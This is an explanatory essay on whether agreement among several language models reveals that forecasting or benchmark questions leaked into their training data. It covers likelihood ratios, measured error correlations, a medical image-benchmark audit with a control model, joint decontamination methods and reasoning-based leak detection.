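Comparing several models' answers to one question might show whether that question is contaminated. The case for this check is strongest when the outcome was hard to foresee. Suppose a little-known candidate wins an election after trailing by 20 points in the last polls, and three models trained separately by different companies all give him a 97% chance of winning. The polls justified only a low probability, so forecasting skill doesn't explain the answers, and it would be a strange coincidence for all three models to assign such a high probability and be right. Reports of the result in all three sets of training data would explain the agreement. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) makes a similar argument about test questions that several models find unusually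 easy, though a control model that could not have been trained on the questions showed the same pattern.

The argument works only if clean models would rarely predict the outcome and the models being compared have no other reason to agree. A clean model is one whose training data contains neither the outcome nor anything that settles it.

### What the models agree on

Agreement on a yes-or-no answer alone is weak evidence, because models can easily agree by chance. Two models that each answer "no" 80% of the time, regardless of the question, will agree on 68% of questions. If most questions resolve "no", they will often both be right.

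Shared high confidence is more informative, since a model that hasn't seen the answer should give an uncertain event a probability well short of 0 or 1. But some events are easy to foresee, and some models are overconfident. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that models from different providers share confident errors more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance.

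Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, shows how often confident agreement between models may only mean that a question was easy. He gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and flagged 154 as probably leaked because all three models were right with a probability above 0.95 or below 0.05. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score was 0.084 on all the questions and 0.100 on the unflagged ones, which implies about 0.04 on the flagged ones. So people also found the flagged questions easy, although the crowd had an advantage if its forecasts date from shortly before the outcomes.

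A shared surprising detail is much stronger evidence that the answer was in the training data than a shared prediction of the outcome. Three clean models might all predict that a government will lose a vote, but they are unlikely to all give the correct margin of 17 votes.

A shared error suggests that the models learned from a common source, which could date from before or after the event. Suppose a newspaper misprints the margin of a vote as 71 and corrects it the next day. If two models both answer 71, their training data probably includes text from after the vote, so the question is contaminated even though the answer is wrong. If both models instead confidently but wrongly predict that the government will win, they may have learned from the same coverage before the vote.

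### Agreement as a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one explanation over another:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement if the answer was in training) / P(agreement if it was not)

A ratio of 1 means that the agreement is not evidence either way. Suppose three models all gave the right answer, and each model is right 95% of the time if the question is contaminated for all three. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time. If they share all their errors, all three are right 95% of the time.

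Now suppose clean models would be right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be right 0.7³ = 34% of the time, so the ratio would be 0.86/0.34, or about 2.5. With fully shared errors, the ratio would be 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. For a harder question that clean models get right only 20% of the time, the ratio is about 107 with independent errors (0.857/0.008) and 4.75 with fully shared ones (0.95/0.20).

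Real models fall between these extremes. The error correlation measures their dependence. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if the models always fail on the same questions. For two models that are each right with probability p, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the chance that both are right as p² + ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the error correlation. On the harder question, this chance is 4% with independent errors and 10.4% with a correlation of 0.4.

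Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often they all agree. On the harder question, with a correlation of 0.4, all three clean models could be right between 0.8% and 10.4% of the time, so the ratio could be between about 9 and about 110. The middle column of the table assumes a simple pattern in which the models are right or wrong together on 40% of questions and independent on the rest.

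| Chance that a clean model is right | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 107 | 10.5 | 4.75 |

A researcher then has to combine the ratio with an initial estimate of the chance of contamination. If that estimate is 20%, agreement on the easier question raises it to 38% with independent errors or 25% with fully shared ones. Agreement on the harder question raises it to 96% or 54%, respectively.

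The value of agreement depends on how hard the question was and how dependent the models are on one another. Adding models helps only if they add independent evidence. If their errors are fully shared, thirty models would give the same ratio of 4.75 as three. A harder question helps even when errors are fully shared. For example, if a clean model would give the correct margin of a vote 2% of the time and a contaminated one 60% of the time, the ratio is 30.

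### Why clean models agree

Developers train their models on much of the same public web, so clean models learn many of the same facts and opinions about what is likely. They may also learn the same human biases. Spiro's three models all overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Before ChatGPT's launch, the Metaculus crowd's bias varied by subject in much the same way as the models' (a correlation of 0.87). This is weak evidence, because it covers only five subjects.

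Models can also resemble each other because one learned from the other's output, or because both learned from a third model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated link between the two models.

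Post-training is another likely cause. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) compared Tulu 3 models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers raters prefer. The error correlation between copies of the same model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Preference optimization could also make different companies' models more alike if the companies reward similar answers, but these results don't show that it does.

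Agreement on forecasting questions can have two more causes. Clean models may repeat the same published human forecast, as in Paleka and colleagues' example of a Manifold question about the mathematics olympiad. If traders put an event at 95%, two models that learned this figure will both seem confident without knowing the outcome. The question's wording can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of Dai and colleagues' yes-or-no questions right using such shortcuts.

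### Measured correlations between models' errors

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These figures are good evidence that models' errors can be dependent without contamination, because memorizing the correct answers can't explain matching wrong ones.

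Other studies calculate the correlation between models' errors over a whole test. Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activations of 15 open models to read their judgments of true and false claims. Chen tested 15 recent models on a mixture of standard tests and on a harder one, MMLU-Pro. Begin and colleagues used questions about common misconceptions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) collected forecasts on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions from four Claude and two Qwen models without search tools.

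| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Chen | Mixture of tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen | MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Begin and colleagues | Common misconceptions | 0.68 (copies of one model) | 0.40 |
| Li and colleagues | Forecasts, events up to the end of 2024 | 0.53 (Claude) | 0.32 |
| Li and colleagues | Forecasts, events from 30 June 2025 | 0.75 (Claude) | 0.53 |

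Choosing models from different companies lowers the correlation but leaves much of it, and the practical gain can be very small. In Gorbett and colleagues' main analysis, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families.

Dependence also makes unanimity less reliable. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 problems, compared with an expected number below one under independence. Problem difficulty, at least as measured by disagreement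 among human annotators, explains little of this.

More accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for shared developers, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend in a study of 130 models that compared only those from different developers. Agreement between today's best models may therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between older ones.

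The correlations for forecasts look higher, but part of the difference comes from how researchers calculate them. Spiro reports an average of 0.77 between his three models, and 0.78 without the flagged questions. He defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that chose their probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, would have an error correlation of 0.86 if half the questions resolved "yes". Li and colleagues' Polymarket figures have a similar problem because they use squared errors. If one model always answered 0.30 and another always answered 0.35, their squared errors would have a correlation of 1. Neither set of figures can replace the 0.4 in the likelihood ratio.

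*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only right and wrong answers. Three models used retrieved evidence to decide how prediction-market questions had resolved, and the correlations between them were 0.53 to 0.69. Much of that correlation may come from the evidence, which was sometimes incomplete or misleading, so the result doesn't show how correlated the models would be without search.

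### Models with cutoffs on both sides of the outcome

The hardest part of the likelihood ratio to estimate is how often clean models would be right. Comparing models with training cutoffs before and after the outcome can help, because the earlier models show how clean models answer the same question. Ideally, developers released the earlier models before the outcome.

In the harder question, clean models have a 20% chance of being right, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. If two models with later cutoffs are both right, the ratio is about 9. If an equally strong model with an earlier cutoff gets the question wrong, the ratio rises to about 38, because clean models that share many errors would probably have failed together. The correlation therefore makes this contrast more informative, even though it weakens the evidence from agreement alone. If the early model is also right, the ratio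 falls to about 2, because the outcome was apparently foreseeable.

The weakness is the assumption that the models are equally strong. Later models usually forecast better, so an older model may fail only because it is a weaker forecaster. Later models may also have seen more of the news leading up to the event. Arunkumar and colleagues found that a difference in model size can look like a difference in cutoff. Seven ordinary open models were right 66% to 83% of the time when asked to tell strong quarters of US growth from weak ones by date alone. ChronoGPT, a small model with training text up to 2024, was right 64% of the time, although its data also ran past almost all of the outcomes. The only ordinary model of similar size did two percentage points better.

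Researchers can reduce this problem by training versions of one model that differ mainly in their cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family with yearly cutoffs. Versions with access to later text predicted stock returns better, raising a trading strategy's Sharpe ratio (its return relative to its risk) from 3.20 to 3.65. Arunkumar and colleagues tested such families on forecasts of economic growth and found no clear effect. Five versions did between 19 points worse and 12 points better on outcomes from before their cutoffs than on later ones, and chance could explain every difference. These models are also small, so they may not retain what a commercial model would.

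For commercial models, researchers can instead check whether the newer model's lead is larger on outcomes that only it could have seen, as Fezzi did with cancer trials. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (Izadyar, 2026) compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose cutoffs are about two years apart. Izadyar asked both models whether economic news would strengthen a currency and built trading strategies from their answers. The models' relative performance did not change significantly after GPT-3.5's cutoff. However, the test covers only two years of outcomes that GPT-4o alone could have seen. The prompts also gave no dates, which makes recall harder, so the result may not apply to a question that names a specific event.

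Li and colleagues' Polymarket data contains a similar comparison. They list cutoffs of July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and January 2026 for Sonnet 4.6, so only the newer model's training data could have included the answers to the 480 questions that resolved between those dates. These make up about 42% of the 1,152 later questions on which they compared the two models, yet Sonnet 4.6 did no better, with a Brier score 0.004 higher. This is some evidence against widespread recall, but if Sonnet 4.6's training data ended in August 2025, the date on Anthropic's help page, many of the 480 outcomes came too late to be in either model's training data.

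Two models can differ on a single question for many reasons besides their training dates, so a pattern across many questions is more convincing, especially if the newer model's advantage ends at its own cutoff, as Zhang and Stadie require.

### Why disagreement does not clear a question

One model may have been trained on an outcome that is missing from the other models' data, for example because its developer has a private news archive or used a later cutoff. Suppose the harder question is contaminated for only one of three models, and their errors are independent. All three would be right 3.8% of the time (0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2), so a researcher who looks for unanimous correct answers would miss the contamination in 96% of cases. The models would disagree 93% of the time, compared with 48% if all three were clean.

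Knowledge is spread unevenly between models, even on ordinary tests. On MMLU-Pro, the best of the 15 models Chen tested got 85% of the questions right, but at least one model was right on 97%. In the Colombian law test, the best model got 90.5% right, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of these extra answers were probably lucky guesses, since 15 models have many chances to guess a multiple-choice answer correctly.

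Models may also disagree when all have seen the outcome, because some fail to recall it. If each of three contaminated models independently gave the right answer 60% of the time, all three would be right only 22% of the time. The four Claude models' errors were less alike on Polymarket events from before 2025, which all four could have seen, than on later events. Patchy recall may help explain this difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the models gave similar, cautious forecasts for the later events.

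Disagreement doesn't show that the models learned different facts, either. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had models from seven providers score the same transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive the text was, but 0.23 for the share of specific words such as names and dates, even though the prompt defined exactly what to count. Two models can therefore give different answers based on identical information, and forecasts leave even more room for interpretation. If one model gives a probability of 0.97 and the others give about 0.4, the first model may have memorized the outcome, or it may have interpreted the same evidence differently.

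## What happened when agreement was tested

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of agreement as a sign of contamination. They used three public benchmarks to audit four open models that answer questions about medical images. In an early draft, they took the close agreement between two of the models as evidence of shared training data, but they withdrew that interpretation after adding a control model.

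### Lists of unusually easy questions

The audit compared which questions each model found unusually easy. It measured this with a score called Min-K%++, which uses the probability that a model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct answer. For each token, the calculation is

z = (log p − μ)/σ

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over all the tokens it could have produced at that point. Min-K%++ is the average of the lowest z values, here the lowest 20%. Text from the training data should contain few tokens to which the model gives a very low probability, so even its lowest z values should be fairly high.

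For each model and benchmark, Xu and colleagues listed the 25 questions with the highest scores, then counted how many questions each pair of models' lists shared. If two lists were unrelated, each question on one would have a 25-in-n chance of being on the other, where n is the number of questions in the benchmark, so the expected overlap would be 25 × 25/n. SLAKE-En, a benchmark of X-rays and other scans, has 1,061 questions, which gives an expected overlap of 0.59 questions. The researchers flagged any pair of models whose overlap was more than ten times the expected number.

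The two models that exceeded this threshold on every benchmark were CheXagent, which specializes in chest X-rays, and LLaVA-OneVision, a general model. Their lists for SLAKE-En were identical, an overlap 42 times the chance level. On PathVQA, a larger benchmark of pathology images, they shared 11 questions, 118 times the chance level. The PathVQA multiple is higher even though the overlap is smaller because the highest possible multiple is n/25, which is 42 for SLAKE-En and 269 for PathVQA.

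Both models also shared 14 questions on the third benchmark, VQA-RAD, which showed no sign of contamination in the audit's other main tests. Shared questions therefore may not mean that both models had trained on them, though that seemed the simplest explanation.

### The control model

Xu and colleagues then ran the same test on BLIP-2, a general image model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions. If the overlap came from shared medical training data, BLIP-2's lists should have been different. The table shows how many of the 25 questions each pair of models shared.

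| Benchmark | Expected by chance | CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision | CheXagent and BLIP-2 | LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE-En | 0.59 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| PathVQA | 0.09 | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| VQA-RAD | 1.39 | 14 | 21 | 18 |

On PathVQA and VQA-RAD, BLIP-2 overlapped more with each of the two suspected models than they did with each other. Xu and colleagues concluded that overlap alone can't identify contaminated questions. They did not rule out contamination, since either suspected model could still have trained on some of the questions.

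BLIP-2 is an imperfect control because all three benchmarks were public before its release, so its training data could have included them without any record of it. Still, a simpler explanation for the overlap is that the shared SLAKE-En questions mostly have short answers from a small set of options, such as "yes", "no" or the name of an organ. Such answers can be easy for several models that haven't seen the questions.

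Xu and colleagues describe the problem with a formula for the score of model m on question i:

score = gₘeᵢ + bₘ + noise + contamination

Here eᵢ is how easy the question is for any model, gₘ is how strongly the model's score responds to easiness, and bₘ is a constant for that model. Even if the contamination term is zero everywhere, two models with a large g will put the same easy questions at the top of their lists. Noise has more influence on the order for a model with a small g, so its list will look different. This fits the results for the other two models in the audit, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, whose lists had almost nothing in common with those of CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision.

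The researchers also simulated a related test, which compares a model's score on each question with the median score of the other models. None of the five simulated models had seen any of the questions, but the test flagged 30.7% of the questions for each of the three models with a large g.

The best evidence of contamination on SLAKE-En was for a different model, Qwen2.5-VL. It came from another of the audit's tests, which checks whether a model gives a higher likelihood to a benchmark in its published order than in random orders, as it might after training on the published file. Qwen2.5-VL met the test's threshold on SLAKE-En (p = 0.0005), while BLIP-2 and a second control model did not. Yet Qwen2.5-VL's list of easy questions shared nothing with CheXagent's or LLaVA-OneVision's, so a researcher who relied on overlapping lists would have suspected the wrong models.

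### What carries over to forecasting

The size of these overlaps is weak evidence about forecasting. The medical models gave short answers about images, and the score measured how predictable the answer's wording was. A forecasting model gives a probability for an event, and many questions have only two possible answers.

The explanation for the overlap applies better to forecasting. Two clean models that both tend to forecast confidently will share many of their most confident correct forecasts on foreseeable questions, just as CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision shared their easiest questions. If a model whose training data predates the outcomes has a similar set of confident correct forecasts, the overlap isn't evidence of contamination.

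Forecasting researchers can also use a model whose weights were fixed before the event, which is a better control than BLIP-2. The medical benchmarks had been public for years, so Xu and colleagues had to rely on documentation from BLIP-2's developer.

### Sharing a cutoff did not increase agreement

If training data were a major cause of agreement, we might expect models with the same cutoff to agree more. Boustanifar and Mansouri checked this with seven models that scored transcripts of 2024 earnings calls. The OpenAI and Mistral models all had a cutoff of October 2023, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.62. Their average correlation with Google's model, whose cutoff was fifteen months later, was also 0.62. Across all 21 pairs of models, the correlation between the gap in cutoffs and agreement was 0.00.

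Google's model was the only one whose training data could have covered the stock market's reaction to every call. Its positivity scores for the calls had a correlation of 0.24 with those reactions, compared with 0.20 for the four models whose training ended before 2024. DeepSeek's cutoff fell during the year, so Boustanifar and Mansouri could compare its scores on earlier and later calls. If those scores had relied on memorized market reactions, their correlation with the reactions should have fallen after the cutoff. It rose from 0.17 to 0.27, and it also rose for the models whose cutoffs fell outside the year.

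A shared cutoff was not an important cause of agreement in this task. The models had the full transcript and were told to use nothing else, so a shared cutoff was unlikely to affect their answers. It could matter much more in forecasting, where a model without search tools has to rely on what it learned in training. With only seven models, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

### Testing each model separately

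Looking for agreement is also the wrong way to build a clean set of questions for comparing several models, because one contaminated model makes the comparison unfair even if the others show no sign of it. In *Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026) therefore count an item as contaminated if any one of the models trained on it.

Their method needs a calibration set of items that every model is known to have trained on. It might seem more natural to use items known to be clean, but the method accepts an item only if it looks unlike known training data. The simplest version has four steps:

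1. Give each candidate item a score for each model, such as Min-K%++, where a lower score is stronger evidence that the model did not train on it.
2. For each model, count how many calibration items score as low as the candidate or lower. Add one to this count and divide by the number of calibration items plus one. The result is a p-value. With 99 calibration items, of which one scores as low as the candidate, it is 2/100 = 0.02.
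3. Take the largest of the candidate's p-values across the models. If three models give 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60, the result is 0.60, because the third model's score looks like its score for a training item.
4. Sort these maximums and accept the r items with the smallest values, where r is the largest number for which the r-th value is at most αr/n. Here n is the number of candidates and α is the share of contaminated items that the researcher will tolerate.

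The third step works because at least one model trained on each contaminated item. That model's p-value for the item will be below 0.02 at most 2% of the time, and the maximum p-value can't be smaller, so it too will be below 0.02 at most 2% of the time. Comparing items only within one model also means that differences in g don't matter, because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

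The guarantee applies to the accepted set as a whole and doesn't give the probability that a particular item is clean. With α at 10%, at most 10% of the accepted items should be contaminated on average, so a set of 100 could still contain about ten contaminated items.

Selecting items separately for each model and keeping only those that pass for every model doesn't give the same guarantee. When Liu and colleagues simulated this with four models and a 10% target, 36.6% of the remaining items were contaminated. Combining the selections reduces the number of accepted items but leaves in many of each model's mistakes, so the share of mistakes can rise.

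Taking the maximum p-value is very strict when there are many models. If all eight models trained on an item and their p-values were independent, the chance that every one fell below 0.1 would be one in 100 million. The researchers' main method, Joint Envelope Conformal Selection, makes the test less strict by estimating how the maximum p-values behave for contaminated items. In the simulation, 3.8% of the items it accepted were contaminated. Its guarantee is weaker than the simple version's because it holds only as the number of candidates becomes large and needs further assumptions about the p-values.

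Liu and colleagues also tested the method on real texts, using groups of 16 models that they had fine-tuned on known items. The average share of contaminated items stayed below the target, but a method can achieve that by accepting almost nothing, and the share of clean items this one kept varied widely. With Pythia models, Min-K%++ and a 10% target, it kept 44.7% of the clean items in a set of arXiv texts, compared with 9.4% for the simple version. On a set of Wikipedia texts, the method kept only 0.3% of the clean items.

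### Why the guarantee may not hold for forecasting questions

The calibration set is the biggest difficulty in applying the method to forecasting questions, because the guarantee assumes that contaminated candidates resemble the calibration items. A researcher could build the set from outcomes well before the earliest cutoff, and about 100 items were enough in Liu and colleagues' tests. But the outcomes that every model has certainly seen are mostly famous ones with years of coverage. A contaminated question about a recent local election might have only two reports in the training data, so it would look much less familiar than the calibration items, and the method could accept it as clean.

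Matching calibration items to the candidates by subject, age and amount of coverage would help, but would also make it harder to be sure that every model had trained on the calibration items.

The method also tests whether an exact text was in the training data, so it could miss an outcome that a model learned from news reports. Liu and colleagues leave paraphrases and near-duplicates to future work, and news reports differ even more from the question's wording. A score based on what the model recalls about the event would suit forecasting questions better than Min-K%++. Min-K%++ also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. The rest of the procedure could stay the same, since it works with any score.

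### Agreement on forecasting questions

Spiro used agreement between models to flag 154 Metaculus questions as probably leaked. He did this to check whether his main result depended on those questions, and did not test how accurate the flags were. Without the flagged questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242, and the other two models' scores worsened by similar amounts. This isn't evidence that the flags were right, because the rule removes only questions that all three models answered correctly with high confidence. Removing those would worsen the scores even if no question had leaked.

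An agreement test would need models' errors to be more alike on events they could have seen in training than on later ones. In the Polymarket results from Li and colleagues, the Claude models' errors were less alike on the events they could have seen. For the two Qwen models, which had a much earlier cutoff, the correlation between errors barely changed (0.51 on events up to the end of 2024 and 0.56 on those from mid-2025 onwards).

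However, the models may have remembered too few outcomes from the earlier set to show whether agreement reveals contamination. The Claude models' Brier scores were slightly worse on that set (0.196 to 0.220) than on the later one (0.183 to 0.192).

Li and colleagues do report one possible sign of memorization. On events before the end of 2024, the Claude models did at least as well on the most heavily traded markets as on the least traded ones, but on later events they did worse on the heavily traded markets. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized prominent events, but the larger Qwen model showed the same change, and to a greater degree than three of the four Claude models. According to Li and colleagues, both sets of events came after Qwen's October 2023 cutoff. If so, Qwen serves as a control, as BLIP-2 did in the medical audit, and the pattern doesn't require memorization.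 The control is uncertain because the researchers drew on markets from as early as 2021, and some in the earlier set may predate Qwen's cutoff.

An agreement test that looks for shared high confidence could also miss a lot of contamination. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about questions from Manifold. Eleven had cutoffs late enough for some of the outcomes to be in their training data. All eleven were more accurate on those questions than on later ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points, but only two gave significantly more extreme probabilities. Differences in difficulty may explain some of the accuracy gain. A rule like Spiro's, which requires probabilities above 0.95 or below 0.05, would miss any recall that moved a forecast only to 0.8.

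Models can also give almost identical forecasts without having seen the answers. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss in football matches, and the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.943. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. A model that remembered the results would have scored close to zero, so widespread recall can't explain the agreement.

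No published study appears to have tested agreement on forecasting questions with a negative control, so nobody knows how often such a test would raise a false alarm.

### Controls that a forecasting study would need

A researcher could use a model released before the outcomes as a control by comparing its list of most confident correct forecasts with those of later models. If the early model's list overlaps with the later models' lists as much as those lists overlap with one another, the questions were probably just easy. Forecasts that ForecastBench stored before the events happened could also serve as a control.

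The early model needs to be about as capable as the later ones, because newer models can agree more for reasons unrelated to contamination. When Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated part of their study with newer OpenAI and Google models, the correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the task of measuring the share of specific words in a transcript. That task had no outcome the models could have memorized, and the newer ones agreed more because they counted more accurately.

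A second control would apply Spiro's rule to questions whose outcomes became public after all three models' training had ended. Suppose the rule flagged 20% of these later questions. If they were as hard as his 568 original questions, it would flag about 114 of the originals even without contamination, which would account for most of the 154 flags. The later questions would need similar subjects, time horizons and shares of "yes" outcomes, and human forecasts made at the time could help match their difficulty.

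Tests based on shared details need their own control. Two models might give the same margin for a parliamentary vote without having seen the result, because they share a habit of guessing certain numbers or work out the margin from the number of seats each party holds. To find out how often this happens, a researcher could ask them for the margins of votes that took place after both models' training ended.

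*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) shows how useful such a comparison can be, although it tests models one at a time. The researchers asked two closed models to pick which of four descriptions of a place had appeared word for word in a public dataset. One model, Jev-1.14, picked the published description 28.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then repeated the test with 200 new descriptions in place of the published ones, made by combining details from different places. The model picked these 30.6% of the time even though they had never been published, so its preference must have come from something in the style of the text.

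A study would also need some questions known to be contaminated, because a test that never flags anything would pass every negative control. Researchers could create these questions by planting outcomes, as in Zhang and Stadie's experiment. They could plant the same outcomes in models from several developers, vary the number of documents about each outcome, and measure how many are needed before the models' agreement rises above that of clean copies. They should plant some outcomes in only one model's training data, since an agreement test is most likely to miss those.

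## Judging a single question without the training data

Someone without access to the training data can roughly judge whether a question is contaminated by combining dates, comparisons between models and direct questioning of the model. They have to judge the question separately for each model, because it can be contaminated for one and clean for another.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Find the outcome date. Look for the first public report of the answer, and note any earlier report that nearly decided it.
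2. Put two dates on each model's cutoff. The early date is the disclosed cutoff. The late date is the last day on which data could have entered the weights, which is the final collection date if the developer publishes one and otherwise the release date.
3. Compare the outcome date and the forecast date with both.
4. Ask models on both sides of the outcome for a forecast. At least one should have been on sale before the outcome, and it should be about as capable as the others.
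5. Ask each model for details of the outcome that the question doesn't contain, such as a margin or a name. Use several wordings, and ask the same about similar events from after the late date to see how often the model guesses correctly.
6. Read the model's reasoning for facts from after the forecast date.

A question is "probably exposed" if the outcome was widely reported well before the early date, or if the model gives a correct detail that it could hardly have guessed. It is "probably clean" if the forecast date and the outcome both fall after the late date and the other steps reveal no sign of exposure. Every other question is "undetermined".

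The second step is easy to get wrong. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report by Alur, Stadie and colleagues on a forecasting system built on OpenAI's o3, gives two cutoff dates for o3. It rules out leaks from pretraining because the model's pretraining cutoff is October 2023, but elsewhere it gives OpenAI's reported knowledge cutoff as 31 May 2024. One of the report's test sets has a forecast date of 21 July 2024, almost nine months after the first cutoff but only seven weeks after the second. A buffer of a few months would allow this test set if measured from the first cutoff, but not from the second.

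The comparison in the fourth step is weak evidence on a single question because, as Boustanifar and Mansouri point out, cutoff and model identity are almost perfectly correlated when the models come from different companies.

Only the dates can support a verdict of "probably clean". Testing a model's recall and reading its reasoning can show that it knows an outcome, but can't rule this out.

### Why skill and memory look the same

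*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) explains why questioning a model can't rule out that its training data contained the answer. A backtest is supposed to measure what a model would forecast if it had been trained only on text from before the forecast date. That model doesn't exist, so the researcher questions one trained by the same method on everything up to today.

If the existing model gives the right answer, it may have recalled the outcome, or the missing version might also have been right, through skill. If the answer is wrong, the missing version might have made the same mistake, or the existing model might be using its later knowledge to imitate what people believed at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that every answer from the existing model is compatible with every possible answer from the missing one, however the researcher words the instruction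 to ignore later events. Economists call the missing version's answer "non-identified", meaning that no amount of the available data would reveal it.

Their tests on GPT-4o show that such an instruction can have little effect. They told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones. For quarters after its real cutoff of October 2023, it was right 40% of the time, but that period has only about five quarters.

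A model that fails to recall one fact about an event may still recall another, so a recall test gives only a minimum for what the model knows. In one test, researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a furniture company's earnings call. GPT-4o still identified the company (Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year from the generic business language that remained. Keeping only the questions whose answers a model fails to recall therefore doesn't produce a clean set.

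The argument doesn't apply if the training data ended before the forecast date, because the two versions are then the same model and its forecast measures skill directly. It can apply to some questions whose outcome is missing from the training data, because the model may have read news from after the forecast date that points towards the outcome, as in the earlier example of the departing chief executive.

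The proof also covers only what a researcher can learn from the contaminated model's answers without further assumptions. A researcher can draw those assumptions from other models. For example, Zhang and Stadie's estimates of score inflation rely on a control model. These estimates are informative, though their accuracy depends on the choice of control.

Finally, it is easier to establish whether a question was exposed than what the model would have forecast without the exposure. Successful recall is conclusive, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues say, when the model gives an exact figure that nobody could have guessed, but many figures are guessable. GPT-4o's answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points before its cutoff and 0.26 points after it. Because the rate moves slowly, an answer within a quarter of a point is very weak evidence of recall, though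 giving the exact rate month after month would be strong evidence.

### Reading the reasoning for later knowledge

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a leak. Alur and colleagues published a prompt for a second language model to judge forecasts that were very confident and correct. The judge receives the question, the date limit, the resolution date, the correct answer, the forecast and the reasoning behind it. It looks for statements of the outcome, past-tense descriptions of events after the date limit, and information that became available only later. It can search the web to date a statement, and the prompt includes a warning not to mistake good forecasting for foreknowledge.

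Alur and colleagues used their judge mainly to find leaks in search results, and they checked 502 of its decisions by hand. The judge flagged 81 results, of which 16 contained a real leak, and missed nine other leaks. It caught 64% of the leaks, and four out of five flags were false alarms. They stress that unflagged results were reliably clean, as 412 of the 421 were. But leaks were rare in the sample, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been correct for about 95% of the results.

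Leaks from the weights are probably harder to catch than leaks from search. A search result includes a passage from a web page that the judge can check, but when a model draws on its weights, its output may contain nothing about the source of its confidence.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits the reasoning behind a forecast into single factual claims and finds the date each first became public. A claim counts as leaked if that date is after the forecast date.

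The method then measures how much each claim matters. It shows the model different subsets of the claims, asks for a forecast each time, and calculates how much adding a given claim changes the forecast on average. This average is the claim's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. The leakage score is

leakage = Σ|φᵢ|ℓᵢ / Σ|φᵢ|

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of claim i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the claim is leaked and 0 if it isn't. If three claims have values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is leaked, the score is 0.2/0.4, or 50%.

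One of their examples shows why the dates need outside checking. The question asked whether Elon Musk would be sanctioned for his tweet about buying out Tesla, and the forecast date was 1 September 2018. Qwen3.5-35B's explanation contained seven claims. Three described real events from August. Another three concerned Musk's settlement with the US financial regulator. The model dated the settlement to late August, but a search showed that it came on 29 September. The last claim mentioned the $20 million fine, which reveals that he was sanctioned. These four leaked claims had 46% of the total weight. A judge that relied on the model's own dates would have accepted three of them.

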